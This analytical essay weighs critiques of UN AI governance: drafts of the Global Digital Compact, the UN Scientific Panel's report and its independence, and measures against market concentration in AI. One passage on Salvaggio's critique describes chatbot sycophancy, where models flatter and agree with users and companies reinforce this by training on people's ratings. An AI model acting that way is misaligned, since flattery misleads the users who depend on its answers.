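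| Data flows across borders | "Maximize" them | Let data "flow with trust" | As in Rev. 1 | Adds "to mutual benefit" | As in Rev. 3 |
| Private investment in AI | Encouraged alongside public investment | The same, with a special appeal to the private sector | More public and private investment | More investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy" | As in Rev. 3 |

Paragraph 8(f) barely changed after May. The May version included a promise that the benefits of digital cooperation would be "fairly and equitably distributed", but "and equitably" was absent from June onwards. Every later version kept the claim that inclusion requires tackling concentration.

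The July revision weakened much of the surrounding text. It removed the fund, along with the earlier drafts' claim that uncoordinated regulation was contributing to "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it". It also replaced an even-handed appeal for public and private investment in AI with one that singled out private companies and philanthropy. This is good evidence for McNeil's critique, because governments gave the private sector a larger role just as they withdrew the public alternative. The addition of "fair competition" was a small change in the other direction.

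The July draft also removed several numerical targets. Earlier drafts had included targets to keep the price of basic broadband below 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent, and to give at least 80 percent of people basic digital skills. Paragraph 8(f) had no number or deadline, so a government could accept it without having to do anything in particular, which may be why it stayed in the text.

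The changes on technology transfer and data flows are less important than they look. The United Nations zero draft included the word "voluntary" when describing transfers, but a transfer on mutually agreed terms still needs the owner's consent, so removing the word gave poorer countries no new claim on anyone's technology. On data, the zero draft committed governments to implementing Data Free Flow with Trust, a G20-backed approach to moving data across borders with safeguards. Later versions dropped the name and that commitment but kept the idea. In the adopted text, governments promise to identify ways for data to "flow with trust" within and between countries, but the only commitment with a deadline is to advance consultations by 2030 on how their rules differ and how to make such flows easier.

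### Whether any commitment carries out paragraph 8(f)

The paragraph names concentration of both technological capacity and market power. Building capacity in countries that have little can reduce the first. Reducing the second usually requires limiting what dominant companies may do or making it easier for customers to leave them.

The United Nations text has ten commitments on the digital economy, in which governments promise, among other things, to support good legal frameworks, assess their needs, share knowledge, provide technical assistance on request, and help start-ups in developing countries reach markets. The commitment closest to competition policy is to foster an environment in which small and medium-sized businesses can "access and compete in the digital economy". It describes a result without saying how to achieve it. Suppose a Kenyan cloud company complains that a large foreign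 rival charges customers a high fee to move their data out. Kenya's government could quote the commitment, but it contains no agreed test of unfair conduct, no duty to investigate, and no promise of help from the country where the rival has its headquarters.

The term "fair competition" appears only in the introduction to these commitments, which says that a good legal framework promotes it. None of the ten calls for governments to adopt a competition law, review mergers or exchange information with foreign competition authorities. Another commitment, to maintain "stable and resilient" supply chains, could reduce concentration or preserve it. Governments might need a second chip manufacturer to make supply resilient, or they might keep supply stable by continuing to buy from the existing one.

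The commitments on AI do more about capacity. Governments promise to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, and to promote affordable compute, high-performance computing skills, and partnerships that widen access to open models and training data. If they followed through, more countries would have some AI capacity, but market concentration would still depend on which companies won the new business. The two new institutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, can study and discuss market power but can't limit it.

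The most useful commitment against market power may be one on digital public goods, under the Compact's first objective. By 2030, governments are to develop and maintain open-source software, open data, open AI models and open standards. They also promise to promote interoperability, which lets systems from different suppliers work together. Both promises, if kept, would make it cheaper to change suppliers. The negotiations strengthened this part of the text by adding AI models, which the zero draft didn't mention here.

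The Compact also appeals directly to technology companies. Hendrix (2024) collected responses from seven experts in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*. One of them, Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which rates companies' conduct, counts ten calls on companies, covering subjects such as human rights, online safety, transparency and data for researchers. None concerns companies' market position. One is for companies to help develop their own accountability frameworks. Rydzak calls this an appeal for self-regulation by an industry with a poor record, and Lauren Compere, an asset manager, thinks governments and civil society should lead instead.

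So governments made several promises that could partly fulfil the half of paragraph 8(f) that deals with technological capacity. They promised little on market power beyond open technology and a fair environment for small businesses.

### The critics and the defence

A second essay on Bot Populi, written before the adoption and based on the fourth revision, makes this criticism directly. It quotes the ambition in paragraph 8(f) and argues that no corresponding commitments follow. It objects most strongly to the reliance on private investment, and cites research by GSMA, the mobile industry's association. In 2023, only 5 percent of the world's population lived outside the range of mobile broadband, but another 38 percent lived within range and didn't use it. In Africa, this second group grew between 2014 and 2020 even as networks spread. These figures show that building a network doesn't make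 it affordable, but not that private investment made the market more concentrated.

Another example in the essay fits McNeil's argument better. Meta released a translation model that covered 200 languages, including 54 African ones. Two local organisations, Lesan and Ghana NLP, had better systems for Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi. According to Bot Populi, Meta's release nevertheless drove investment away from local businesses. If so, the spread of a dominant company's product weakened its rivals even where theirs was better, and diffusion could increase concentration in this way. But this is a single case, and the essay gives no figures for the lost investment.

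The essay also warns against treating two kinds of interoperability as one. Common data formats help systems exchange information, but making countries' data laws compatible is a political choice. The essay warns that this choice would draw developing countries into a market where they export raw data and import expensive products made with it. Its claim that the Compact's plan for AI capacity is limited to importing foreign models and adapting them with local data goes too far, because both the July draft and the adopted text also promise support for training and developing models.

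Alison Gillwald, who heads Research ICT Africa, sees a "significant erosion" of principles of equity and redress in the final version. She told Hendrix that the Compact and the Advisory Body's report both overstate technology's ability to solve deep human problems and ignore the inequalities that digitalisation is making worse. The lost July targets support her claim of erosion, though the principle on concentration was an improvement on the zero draft. Gillwald and Timcke work for the same think tank, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected critics.

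Gillwald also provides part of the defence, since she thinks reaching any agreement was "perhaps a triumph" given the political tensions of 2024. Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, explains that the text had to be broad for every member state to adopt it. Rydzak mentions a last-minute attempt to derail the adoption. Since one determined government could have caused serious trouble, the negotiators had good reason to avoid wording that the United States or China might reject on behalf of its companies.

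This defence explains the loss of the fund better than it explains the lack of a commitment on competition. None of the five versions in the table contains a specific commitment on competition law, so the drafts give no sign that governments rejected one. A 2023 paper by Correa and colleagues, quoted in the earlier Bot Populi essay, had already suggested using the Compact to encourage national antitrust rules that would help smaller companies in developing countries grow.

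The need for unanimity also didn't stop governments from making specific promises elsewhere, such as to connect every school and hospital to the internet and to refrain from internet shutdowns. A promise to share experience of competition cases in digital markets would have been milder than either, and similar in form to several commitments that everyone accepted. Some governments might have blocked even that, but these drafts don't show whether they would have. The Compact isn't legally binding, as Barbora Bukovská of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 points out in Hendrix, so a mild commitment would have required little of governments and might also have achieved little.

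### How McNeil's claims hold up

"Largely absent" is a misleading description of the Compact. Paragraph 8(f), one of its thirteen principles, is in one respect stronger than anything in the Advisory Body's recommendations, because governments themselves agreed that inclusion *requires* tackling concentrated market power. In McNeil's favour, the paragraph is short, and the Compact's commitments never mention market power by name. It would be more accurate to write that the Compact includes the concern as a principle but commits governments to little action on it.

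This correction weakens McNeil's contrast between the two documents. The Advisory Body wrote about concentration at greater length, but its recommendations would barely have reduced it either. His more general complaint, that the UN criticises concentrated power without doing much about it, applies to both the Advisory Body's report and the Compact.

McNeil also makes the broader claim that the UN has taken the same economic approach to AI since 2019, and much of that approach appears in the 2024 texts. All five versions of the Compact call cross-border data flows "a critical driver of the digital economy", and all five look to private money. The UN AI Advisory Body counts "missed uses" of AI as a loss and writes that the economic gains will require broad adoption. It also reproduces a list of opportunities in emerging markets from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World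 Bank that invests in private companies.

But the Advisory Body was less enthusiastic than this description implies. It wrote that AI development could not be left "to the whims of markets alone", and that experts in each field should check claims about AI's benefits. It also published a survey of more than 120 experts that asked only about AI's positive effects. Just 21 percent thought AI was likely to make a major contribution to the UN's development goals in poorer countries within three years. Two thirds expected it to do nothing to reduce inequality within or between countries. The Compact, too, has long sections on human rights, online safety and disinformation that have little to do with economic growth.

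Texts from 2023 and 2024 can't establish a pattern that began in 2019. That would require UN documents from the earlier years, chosen by a stated rule and read for the same themes. McNeil's study of how the UN talks about AI may supply this, but the Compact and the UN AI Advisory Body's report don't. Some of what McNeil attributes to the UN's approach to AI may also reflect its older approach to development. The Advisory Body notes that the UN has promoted economic development since its founding, partly through trade and foreign investment. A study that started in 2019 couldn't separate this older approach from one specific to AI.

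## Whether a scientific panel can stay out of politics

McNeil complains that the Panel recommends no reform that would directly redistribute control over AI, and that it treats political questions, such as how a country should build compute or attract investment, as though they were scientific. These complaints are hard to satisfy together, because recommending such reforms would make the Panel more political. McNeil would probably answer that the Panel is already political and might as well admit it.

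### The Panel's terms

Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the Panel assesses the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI by bringing together existing research. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may add shorter briefs on particular themes. It has no power to investigate companies. If nobody has published a study of the cloud contracts that poorer countries sign, the Panel can point out the gap but can't demand to see the contracts.

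The Panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, which also narrows what it can study about concentration. For example, it can't examine how far defence contracts help the largest companies grow.

The resolution does not define "non-prescriptive". McNeil quotes the phrase "strictly scientific, non-political", which is how the Panel describes its mandate in the United Nations report, but the phrase doesn't appear in the resolution. The governments that adopted the resolution had a practical purpose in mind, because they stressed that the Panel's work would help improve capacity-building. A panel told to study how market power in AI harms customers would have looked for different research. So some of the emphasis McNeil objects to was there before the Panel had any members.

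The co-chairs defended the ban on recommendations at the launch, before McNeil and the other critics had published. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio said recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make it harder to provide evidence. He argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. Ressa said the approach makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Both see the Global Dialogue as the place where governments work out what to do. But according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel, the Dialogue can't regulate anyone either, so passing the evidence on doesn't guarantee a decision.

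The co-chairs found the separation hard to maintain. In their joint message on the report, which Media Rights Agenda quotes, they wrote that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination" and that most nations' sovereignty was at stake. At the launch, Ressa briefly spoke "not as a panel chair" to say that if governments failed to act, citizens would have to hear about it. Scientists are entitled to political opinions, but the public has to work out which role a co-chair is speaking in.

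### Whose views the report contains

The Panel states in a disclaimer that it alone is responsible for the report, and that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations or of its members' employers. The text reflects a "broad consensus", and members do not have to endorse every point.

This makes it hard to infer what McNeil's headline calls "the UN's vision" from the Panel's text. When the Panel writes that compute credits may help local developers, it shows that a group of experts thought the idea worth mentioning, not that Guterres or 193 governments support it.

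An organisation can formally disown a text and still rely on it, so a disclaimer doesn't settle whether the Panel stays out of politics. In the United Nations press release for the launch, Guterres urged all leaders to act on the Panel's evidence, and Gill called the realities the Panel describes "impossible to set aside". Both were endorsing the evidence, however. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres drew his own lesson about the need for shared rules and promised his proposals on capacity separately.

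McNeil's charge would be stronger if he based it on the Global Digital Compact. In that text, the same governments say that inclusion requires tackling concentrated market power and call for more private investment in AI, and they disclaim neither statement. Guterres's financing report, in which he promises new markets to companies that contribute, would also be better evidence of the UN's policy than anything the Panel wrote.

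### Which responses the Panel lists

McNeil's stronger argument doesn't depend on the Panel's connection to the UN. He writes that political assumptions shape any decision about what counts as an opportunity or a risk and which policies seem feasible, and that the Panel's promise of balance doesn't remove them. Bengio's distinction between truth and preferences doesn't answer this, because choosing which true things to say can still influence a decision. For example, a doctor who accurately describes two drugs but never mentions surgery influences the patient's choice.

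But every assessment has to leave something out, so the argument is weak unless the omissions follow a pattern. They do follow one in the Panel's treatment of possible responses to concentration and the AI divide.

| Response | Treatment in the Panel's report |
|---|---|
| Local compute and data infrastructure | A suggestion, with conditions for attracting private money |
| Talent | Several suggestions, including joint PhD programmes and regional AI residencies |
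| Open-weight models | An account of their benefits and risks |
| AI safety institutes and experts for regulators | A suggestion |
| Pooling resources between countries | A suggestion, with the Global Fund on AI as a possible source of money |
| Competition law | Part of a question about how existing legal frameworks will adapt |
| Taxation | A question about taxes on wages if income shifts to the owners of capital |
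| Public ownership | A mention of "private or public" compute and support for shared public systems in farming, but nothing on public stakes in AI companies |

The Panel describes ways for countries to gain capacity, but it either leaves measures that would limit or tax the dominant companies for further study or doesn't mention them. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the Panel's report warmly but includes changes to tax and social security among the issues the report barely covers.

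The ban on prescriptions doesn't explain this pattern, because the Panel is quite directive on other subjects. In the United Nations report, it writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and it argues against banning minors from all generative AI. It also describes a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". The Panel could surely describe other kinds of regulation without recommending them.

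Ressa said of concentrated power that the report "lays out the levers that exist". That is true of safety testing, for which the Panel describes several methods and their drawbacks, but much less true of market power. The Panel could have said that governments can limit the fees cloud companies charge customers who leave, and reported what studies have found about the effects, without telling any government to do so.

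The Panel knew of work on competition policy, since its market-share figures come from an OECD paper in a series on the subject. Kak had also raised the subject at the UN. In *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly*, she called for a globally coordinated effort to correct distortions in the AI market, so that the firms that control resources can't shut others out.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a similar rule that its reports should be neutral on policy. Its 2022 report on reducing emissions still reviews the evidence on how well carbon taxes, emissions trading and regulation have worked. Carbon taxes are at least as contentious as competition law. The IPCC stays neutral by comparing the options and leaving the choice to governments, and the AI Panel could do the same.

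But the IPCC has much more time. Its assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI Panel first met in March 2026, and Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half. Governments also help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, which gives its treatment of policy some political backing. Bengio cited the wrangling over those summaries as a reason to keep the AI Panel's science separate from policy.

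The need for agreement may also have affected what the panel left out. Ressa said that when forty scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center". Scientists can more easily agree on more training and better data than on breaking up a company or taxing its profits. The panel could therefore drop the more contentious proposals without anyone trying to protect the industry. This explanation is more innocent than political timidity, but the effect is the one McNeil describes, because the remaining proposals tend to leave the present owners in place.

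A longer list of options might not change much. An AFP reporter told the co-chairs that 30 years ago the IPCC had also mostly explained the science, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since given governments recommendations. Bengio answered that scientists can campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do. The Panel could also add the missing options itself in its planned brief on AI governance instruments and their effectiveness. If that brief also leaves out competition law and taxation, lack of time will be a much weaker excuse.

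### Members, donors and secretariat

Four of the Panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a Chinese research laboratory. Most of the others work at universities or research institutes.

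The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or employer and excludes UN employees, but it doesn't exclude people who work for AI companies. Including some of them is reasonable because much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside those companies. Four such members couldn't outvote the other thirty-six, though they could have more influence in a group that works by consensus. There is no evidence that any of them objected to a passage about concentration.

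The Panel's leading health example, the Indian eye-screening programme, shows why disclosure matters. The Panel doesn't mention Google's part in the programme, and Barral's work at Google DeepMind includes healthcare. She may have had no part in choosing the example, which is supported by decent published evidence, but readers of the report can't tell whether she did. A one-line note about Google's role would have helped.

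Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make this kind of secrecy their main complaint. They say they have no evidence of industry capture, but they object that the Panel asks for trust without showing how it earns it. The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and while they serve. It doesn't require anyone to publish those disclosures, and the Panel's report contains none.

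Other scientific bodies handle this differently. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Neither step would cost much or require changing the Panel's mandate.

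The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It doesn't say how much each gave, whether they gave money or services, or whether they attached conditions. The resolution asks for voluntary contributions to be public, and a list of names only minimally complies. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that rich countries and technology wealth fund a body that warns about the concentration of both. Fudan University considers this realistic cooperation, since rich countries have more to give, but it wants their support to bring shared ownership as well as an agenda.

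A donor's name alone says little about influence. Tech Policy Press, which published McNeil as well as Tucker and colleagues, has also received grants from the Omidyar Network. It still published sharp criticism of a body the same donor supports.

The secretariat raises a different problem, because Gill coordinates it and his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also raises its funds. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the office was one of three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates for the Panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments had been unwilling to give this office the secretariat and wanted to draw on the wider UN system instead. The staff include people from several other agencies, but Gill's office is in charge.

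Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the Panel's science and this office, which has its own policy mandate. The UN already claims to have a version of one. According to its FAQ, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The three people who helped with editing and drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. These arrangements are sensible, but outsiders can't check how well they work without records of who changed what.

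If Gill's office influenced the text, the office wouldn't necessarily have played down concentration. GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* reports that in May 2026, while the Panel was working, Gill spoke publicly of an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few zip codes.

Governments also have influence over the Panel. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, but the General Assembly appointed them and may decide in 2027 whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. Members who want the Panel to continue therefore have some reason not to anger the countries where the largest AI companies are based. Suspicion between states was visible at the appointment, when Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the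 Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel for relying on evidence from AI developers even though it warns that developers test their own models. One of their examples, the estimate of how quickly AI agents are managing longer tasks, is a poor one because it comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. They are more convincing when they ask how the Panel chose its priorities and settled disagreements. The Panel reports conflicting studies on jobs and productivity but never says where its own members disagreed. If some members wanted to discuss competition law and others didn't, saying so would have done a lot to help readers understand the gaps in its list of responses.

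### Who is responsible, and who owns the companies

Wording can also hide a political choice. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The EU's AI Act left them out too but still described AI systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The Panel writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

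Salvaggio's best example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". Salvaggio responds that companies strengthened the tendency by training models on people's ratings of their answers, and then released the models. The difference matters for policy because a government that sees flattery as something chatbots developed may wait for a technical fix instead of asking whether companies should be liable for their training methods.

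Salvaggio overstates how far the Panel hides the people involved. In the United Nations report, the Panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. The Panel is inconsistent about this, and its definition is the worst part. Salvaggio blames Bengio's concern with existential risk for the wording, but offers no evidence about who drafted it.

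The IPCC's reports attribute global warming to human activity, and McNeil argues that the Panel could be just as direct about the companies behind AI without giving up scientific neutrality. What causes a harm is a factual question, so even Bengio's strict separation of truth and preferences would allow the Panel to name the cause.

The most radical criticism comes from the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group. Its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) calls on the Panel to make big technology companies' ownership and business model its central finding. The group rejects the idea of a politically neutral report on AI. It argues that comparing countries hides the more important division between the people who own the technology and everyone else. In its example, a call centre worker in Manila and a laid-off customer service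 agent in London have more in common with each other than with the shareholders of the company whose model replaced them.

This goes further than McNeil, who is mostly concerned with states' control over AI. The Manushya Foundation thinks Kenyan workers could be no better off if a Kenyan AI company replaced an American one. It therefore expects the Global Fund on AI to obscure the question of ownership by talking about national capacity. It also points out that the Panel calls "who captures the surplus" the core unresolved question about AI's economic effects but doesn't answer it.

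The Panel's data support only part of the group's central finding, although the group believes the data are already sufficient. The Panel shows that private firms produce nearly all notable models and that a few companies dominate several stages of the supply chain. It has no figures on who owns shares in those companies or how much of the gain goes to shareholders. It also doesn't show that private ownership causes the harms the group describes, such as chatbots that exploit lonely people to keep them talking. Showing that would require research comparing similar products under different owners, because a chatbot from a state company or a charity might also flatter its users if its managers measured success by how long people stayed.

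## What redistributing control would involve

McNeil asks whether the UN is willing to imagine forms of governance that "redistribute control" over AI infrastructure, but he doesn't describe any. Nor does he call for public ownership of AI companies, as more radical critics might. In 2025 and 2026, governments tried several measures that could redistribute some control, with mixed results, but few of these measures involved the UN.

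### Competition law and the right to leave a supplier

Competition authorities and courts can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts or make a dominant company share its resources. In practice, the strongest of these powers belong to the country where the company is based. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and barred it from exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and Gemini AI app. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition to search. Google appealed. An order like this could give smaller companies access to data, one of the main inputs to AI, but a Kenyan court would struggle to enforce such an order against Google.

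Other countries can still regulate how foreign companies sell to their own citizens. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival and bans switching charges from January 2027. Google responded by no longer charging customers in the EU and the UK to move data between clouds they use at the same time.

The law deals with only part of the cost of leaving. The hypothetical hospital network would still have to spend $400,000 on rewriting software and retraining staff. Common technical standards would help more, but they take years to agree on and can hold back new features. For governments, the main expense is hiring lawyers and engineers who can tell whether a company is complying. A company may also decide that a small country's market isn't worth the trouble.

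### Publicly owned and pooled compute

Any government with enough money can build its own computing centre, and several can share one. The EU, the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia committed about €500 million to JUPITER, a supercomputer in western Germany that opened in September 2025. Public institutions decide who may use it, so a researcher who needs it for a month doesn't have to rent time from Amazon. But JUPITER runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so the project also gave Nvidia another large customer.

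*At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a more ambitious proposal by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. At the General Assembly in September 2026, he called for a "coalition of the independents" to pool compute and build a shared open-source frontier model, and urged states not to become "vassals" of either superpower. Members could keep using the shared model if American companies withdrew theirs, but they would have to pay for a new one every year or two to stay near the frontier.

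CADE reports a similar proposal from civil society for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. A central hub would coordinate a network of research centres and give innovators and researchers from developing countries access to public compute. The members would have to agree on who hosts the machines, who gets time on them and who pays to replace the chips when they wear out.

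Much useful work needs far less computing power. At the Global Dialogue, a speaker from Kyrgyzstan's High Technology Park described an open-source model that turns text into speech in more than 15 languages, including Kyrgyz. According to the United Nations' transcript of the *Setting the Scene* session, he said its developers trained it in six hours on eight processors and that it runs on an ordinary laptop. A shared centre could support many projects of this size for far less than the largest companies spend, but it would do little to reduce those companies' control of frontier models.

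### Technology transfer

Technology transfer means passing on the designs and know-how behind a product as well as selling the product. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for "mandated" transfer in AI, combined with technical assistance. The seller's home government would have to compel the transfer, or a buyer would have to make it a condition of sale.

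Governments are unlikely to make companies share AI chip technology, since they didn't agree to do so for vaccines even after a pandemic that killed millions. After the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, developing countries wanted strong rules on sharing technology in the Pandemic Agreement, which World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025. The final text promotes transfer "as mutually agreed", which, according to a footnote, means willingly. The Global Digital Compact uses much the same wording.

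The benefit would also vary with the technology. A country whose engineers learn to run and adapt an AI system can do without the supplier's staff fairly soon, but one that received Nvidia's chip designs would still need TSMC's factories and ASML's machines to make the chips.

### Conditions on public contracts

A government can also ask for technology transfer when it buys an AI system, without a treaty. Barbados did so with Amini, a company that builds AI and data systems for governments in the Global South. Amini's founder told the United Nations session that the company had digitised millions of government records and that the data stays in Barbados, on infrastructure the government controls. All of Amini's government contracts oblige it to transfer skills. It trains local engineers and data managers, usually over two to three years, and hands over each part of the system when they are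 ready to run it.

This is the company's own account of its work, and it leaves out how much Barbados has taken over so far. The founder also said that ministers could use the capabilities of frontier models without sending sensitive data abroad, but didn't say whose models they were. Barbados may therefore control its records and still depend on a foreign developer for the next version of the model. Even so, the contract, unlike the Panel's suggestion about compute credits, addresses what happens when the supplier leaves.

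At the same session, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, proposed another condition, that a government set up an independent evaluation body and buy only from companies whose systems pass its tests. Chowdhury argued that the power to define good performance matters more than the power to build the model. A speaker in another United Nations transcript made the related point that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because those with the most compute have more influence over which risks and languages get tested.

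Strict conditions can put off bidders and raise prices, and a small country may offer too little business to bargain as effectively as a large buyer. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to protect themselves from vendor lock-in when they buy AI, including through terms on moving data and transferring knowledge. A finance ministry in Africa could ask for the same terms and cite the US policy as a precedent.

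Funders could impose similar conditions. At the United Nations session, a representative of the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity, asked who would own a health ministry's model and who could still run it once the grant ended. He also asked what obligations funders and vendors should have to keep such systems locally owned and working after ten years. The proposed Global Fund on AI could set these obligations in its rules before it gives out any money.

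### Taxes on AI rents

A tax would let governments recover some of the rents that dominant suppliers collect. But a foreign cloud company can earn a lot of revenue in a country while reporting little taxable profit there. Some countries have responded by taxing digital revenue directly.

Canada planned to collect a 3 percent tax on large companies' revenue from online marketplaces, advertising, social media and user data. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada cancelled it two days later. The tax wasn't aimed at AI, but most of the companies that would have paid it were American, and the same would be true of a tax on AI rents. A country with less bargaining power than Canada would probably find such a tax even harder to keep.

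A tax by itself also does little to shift control. If a cloud company added the 3 percent to its bills, a hospital network that spends $1 million a year would pay $30,000 more and depend on the company just as much. The revenue could pay for public compute or for engineers to negotiate better contracts, but only if the government chose to spend it that way.

The UN has a more direct role here than in the other measures. Its member states are negotiating a framework convention on tax cooperation, with a protocol on income from cross-border services in the digital economy, and aim to finish in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The convention could change which countries get to tax the profits from AI services, though it isn't specifically about AI and McNeil doesn't mention it.

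### When spreading AI and reducing concentration conflict

McNeil wants the UN to admit that spreading AI and challenging concentration are "fundamentally different" objectives. António Guterres pursued both in one speech when he opened the Global Dialogue on 6 July, two weeks before McNeil's article. According to the United Nations transcript, he warned that a handful of companies and countries held the compute, data and talent, and that "the longer we wait, the harder that concentration sets." Later in the speech he said that AI, used well and shared widely, could "compress decades of development into years". He said penicillin and electricity had taken decades to reach the poor, but AI "does not have to wait".

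This speech would have served McNeil better than the Panel's report, because the same person gives the warning and makes the case for speed. But it doesn't establish a contradiction. A policy serves both aims if it leads more people to use AI while the dominant companies win a smaller share of the new business than they have of the existing market. The measures above, and credits for a single company's cloud, would probably have these effects:

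| Measure | Use of AI | Market concentration | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to switch cloud company | Higher, if competition lowers prices | Lower in cloud computing | Somewhat lower |
| Pooled public compute | Higher | Lower in cloud computing, but not in chips | Lower, except for new chips |
| Technology transfer | Higher, but slowly | Little change unless recipients become competitors | Lower |
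| Conditions on public contracts | Lower at first if bidders drop out | Lower if smaller suppliers win | Lower |
| Tax on revenue | Slightly lower if customers bear the cost | Little change | Little change unless the money buys alternatives |
| Credits for one company's cloud | Higher | Higher if the customers stay | Higher |

The objectives therefore conflict over some policies but not others. Credits for one cloud provider encourage adoption but make a country more dependent on that provider. A revenue tax could slow adoption without making the market more competitive. The right to switch suppliers is most likely to serve both aims, because it lets a country adopt AI now and leave a bad supplier later.

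The clearest conflict is in American policy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a July 2025 executive order that promotes AI exports. The order aims to keep the United States dominant by getting the world to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. The US government is deliberately pursuing the outcome that McNeil fears the UN will cause by accident.

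Delay would avoid the conflict, but it would harm patients. The eye-screening programme in India has referred several thousand patients with severe disease a year. Doctors would have found some of them without the software, but a state that postponed a similar programme for two years could leave many people with treatable disease undiagnosed, and they could lose their sight. The delay would have almost no effect on Nvidia's market share, because poorer countries buy so little of the world's compute.

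Waiting could also hurt the companies that might one day compete with the leaders. A local developer of speech software needs paying customers, and public agencies are often the first. If those agencies put off buying AI for five years, the developer may go out of business, while Google and Microsoft can rely on sales to other customers.

Some delays are still worthwhile. The hospital network could spend three months negotiating the right to move its data, and a ministry shouldn't use a Tigrinya translator that confuses antibiotics with insecticides. Some promises of rapid progress also don't deserve belief. Hendrix reports that Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa criticised the lack of evidence for the claim that AI will be a "great equalizer", a phrase Guterres used in Geneva.

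### What developing countries asked for

Many governments at the Global Dialogue shared McNeil's worry about dependence. Kenya's minister said countries in the Global South could remain "consumers of technologies that they did not shape". Eswatini's prime minister wanted support for "sovereign capability" in small developing states and enforceable rules, saying voluntary principles were not enough. Algeria warned that AI could increase dependence and called for a just global agreement. Lesotho thought open-source software, open data and open models could reduce dependence and lower costs.

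Costa Rica's minister came closest to McNeil's position. She said Latin America and the Caribbean had more than 660 million people but only 1 percent of global investment in AI. In her view, expanding adoption wouldn't be enough, and countries also needed to develop their own solutions, influence standards and keep a fair share of the value AI creates.

None of these governments asked to slow adoption. Kenya wanted affordable compute and fair financing, Botswana wanted help with infrastructure and skills, and Tanzania wanted technology transfer and investment. Cambodia said governance should enable AI's potential, not constrain it, and described private companies as partners rather than "subjects of regulation". According to Hendrix, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly in September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

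The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, also put capacity first. It said the Panel had confirmed the group's concerns about concentration, and that the next AI divide would be about the capacity to shape the technology, not just access to it. It asked for capacity-building, voluntary financing, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN. It did not mention competition law or taxes on AI companies. It said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships."

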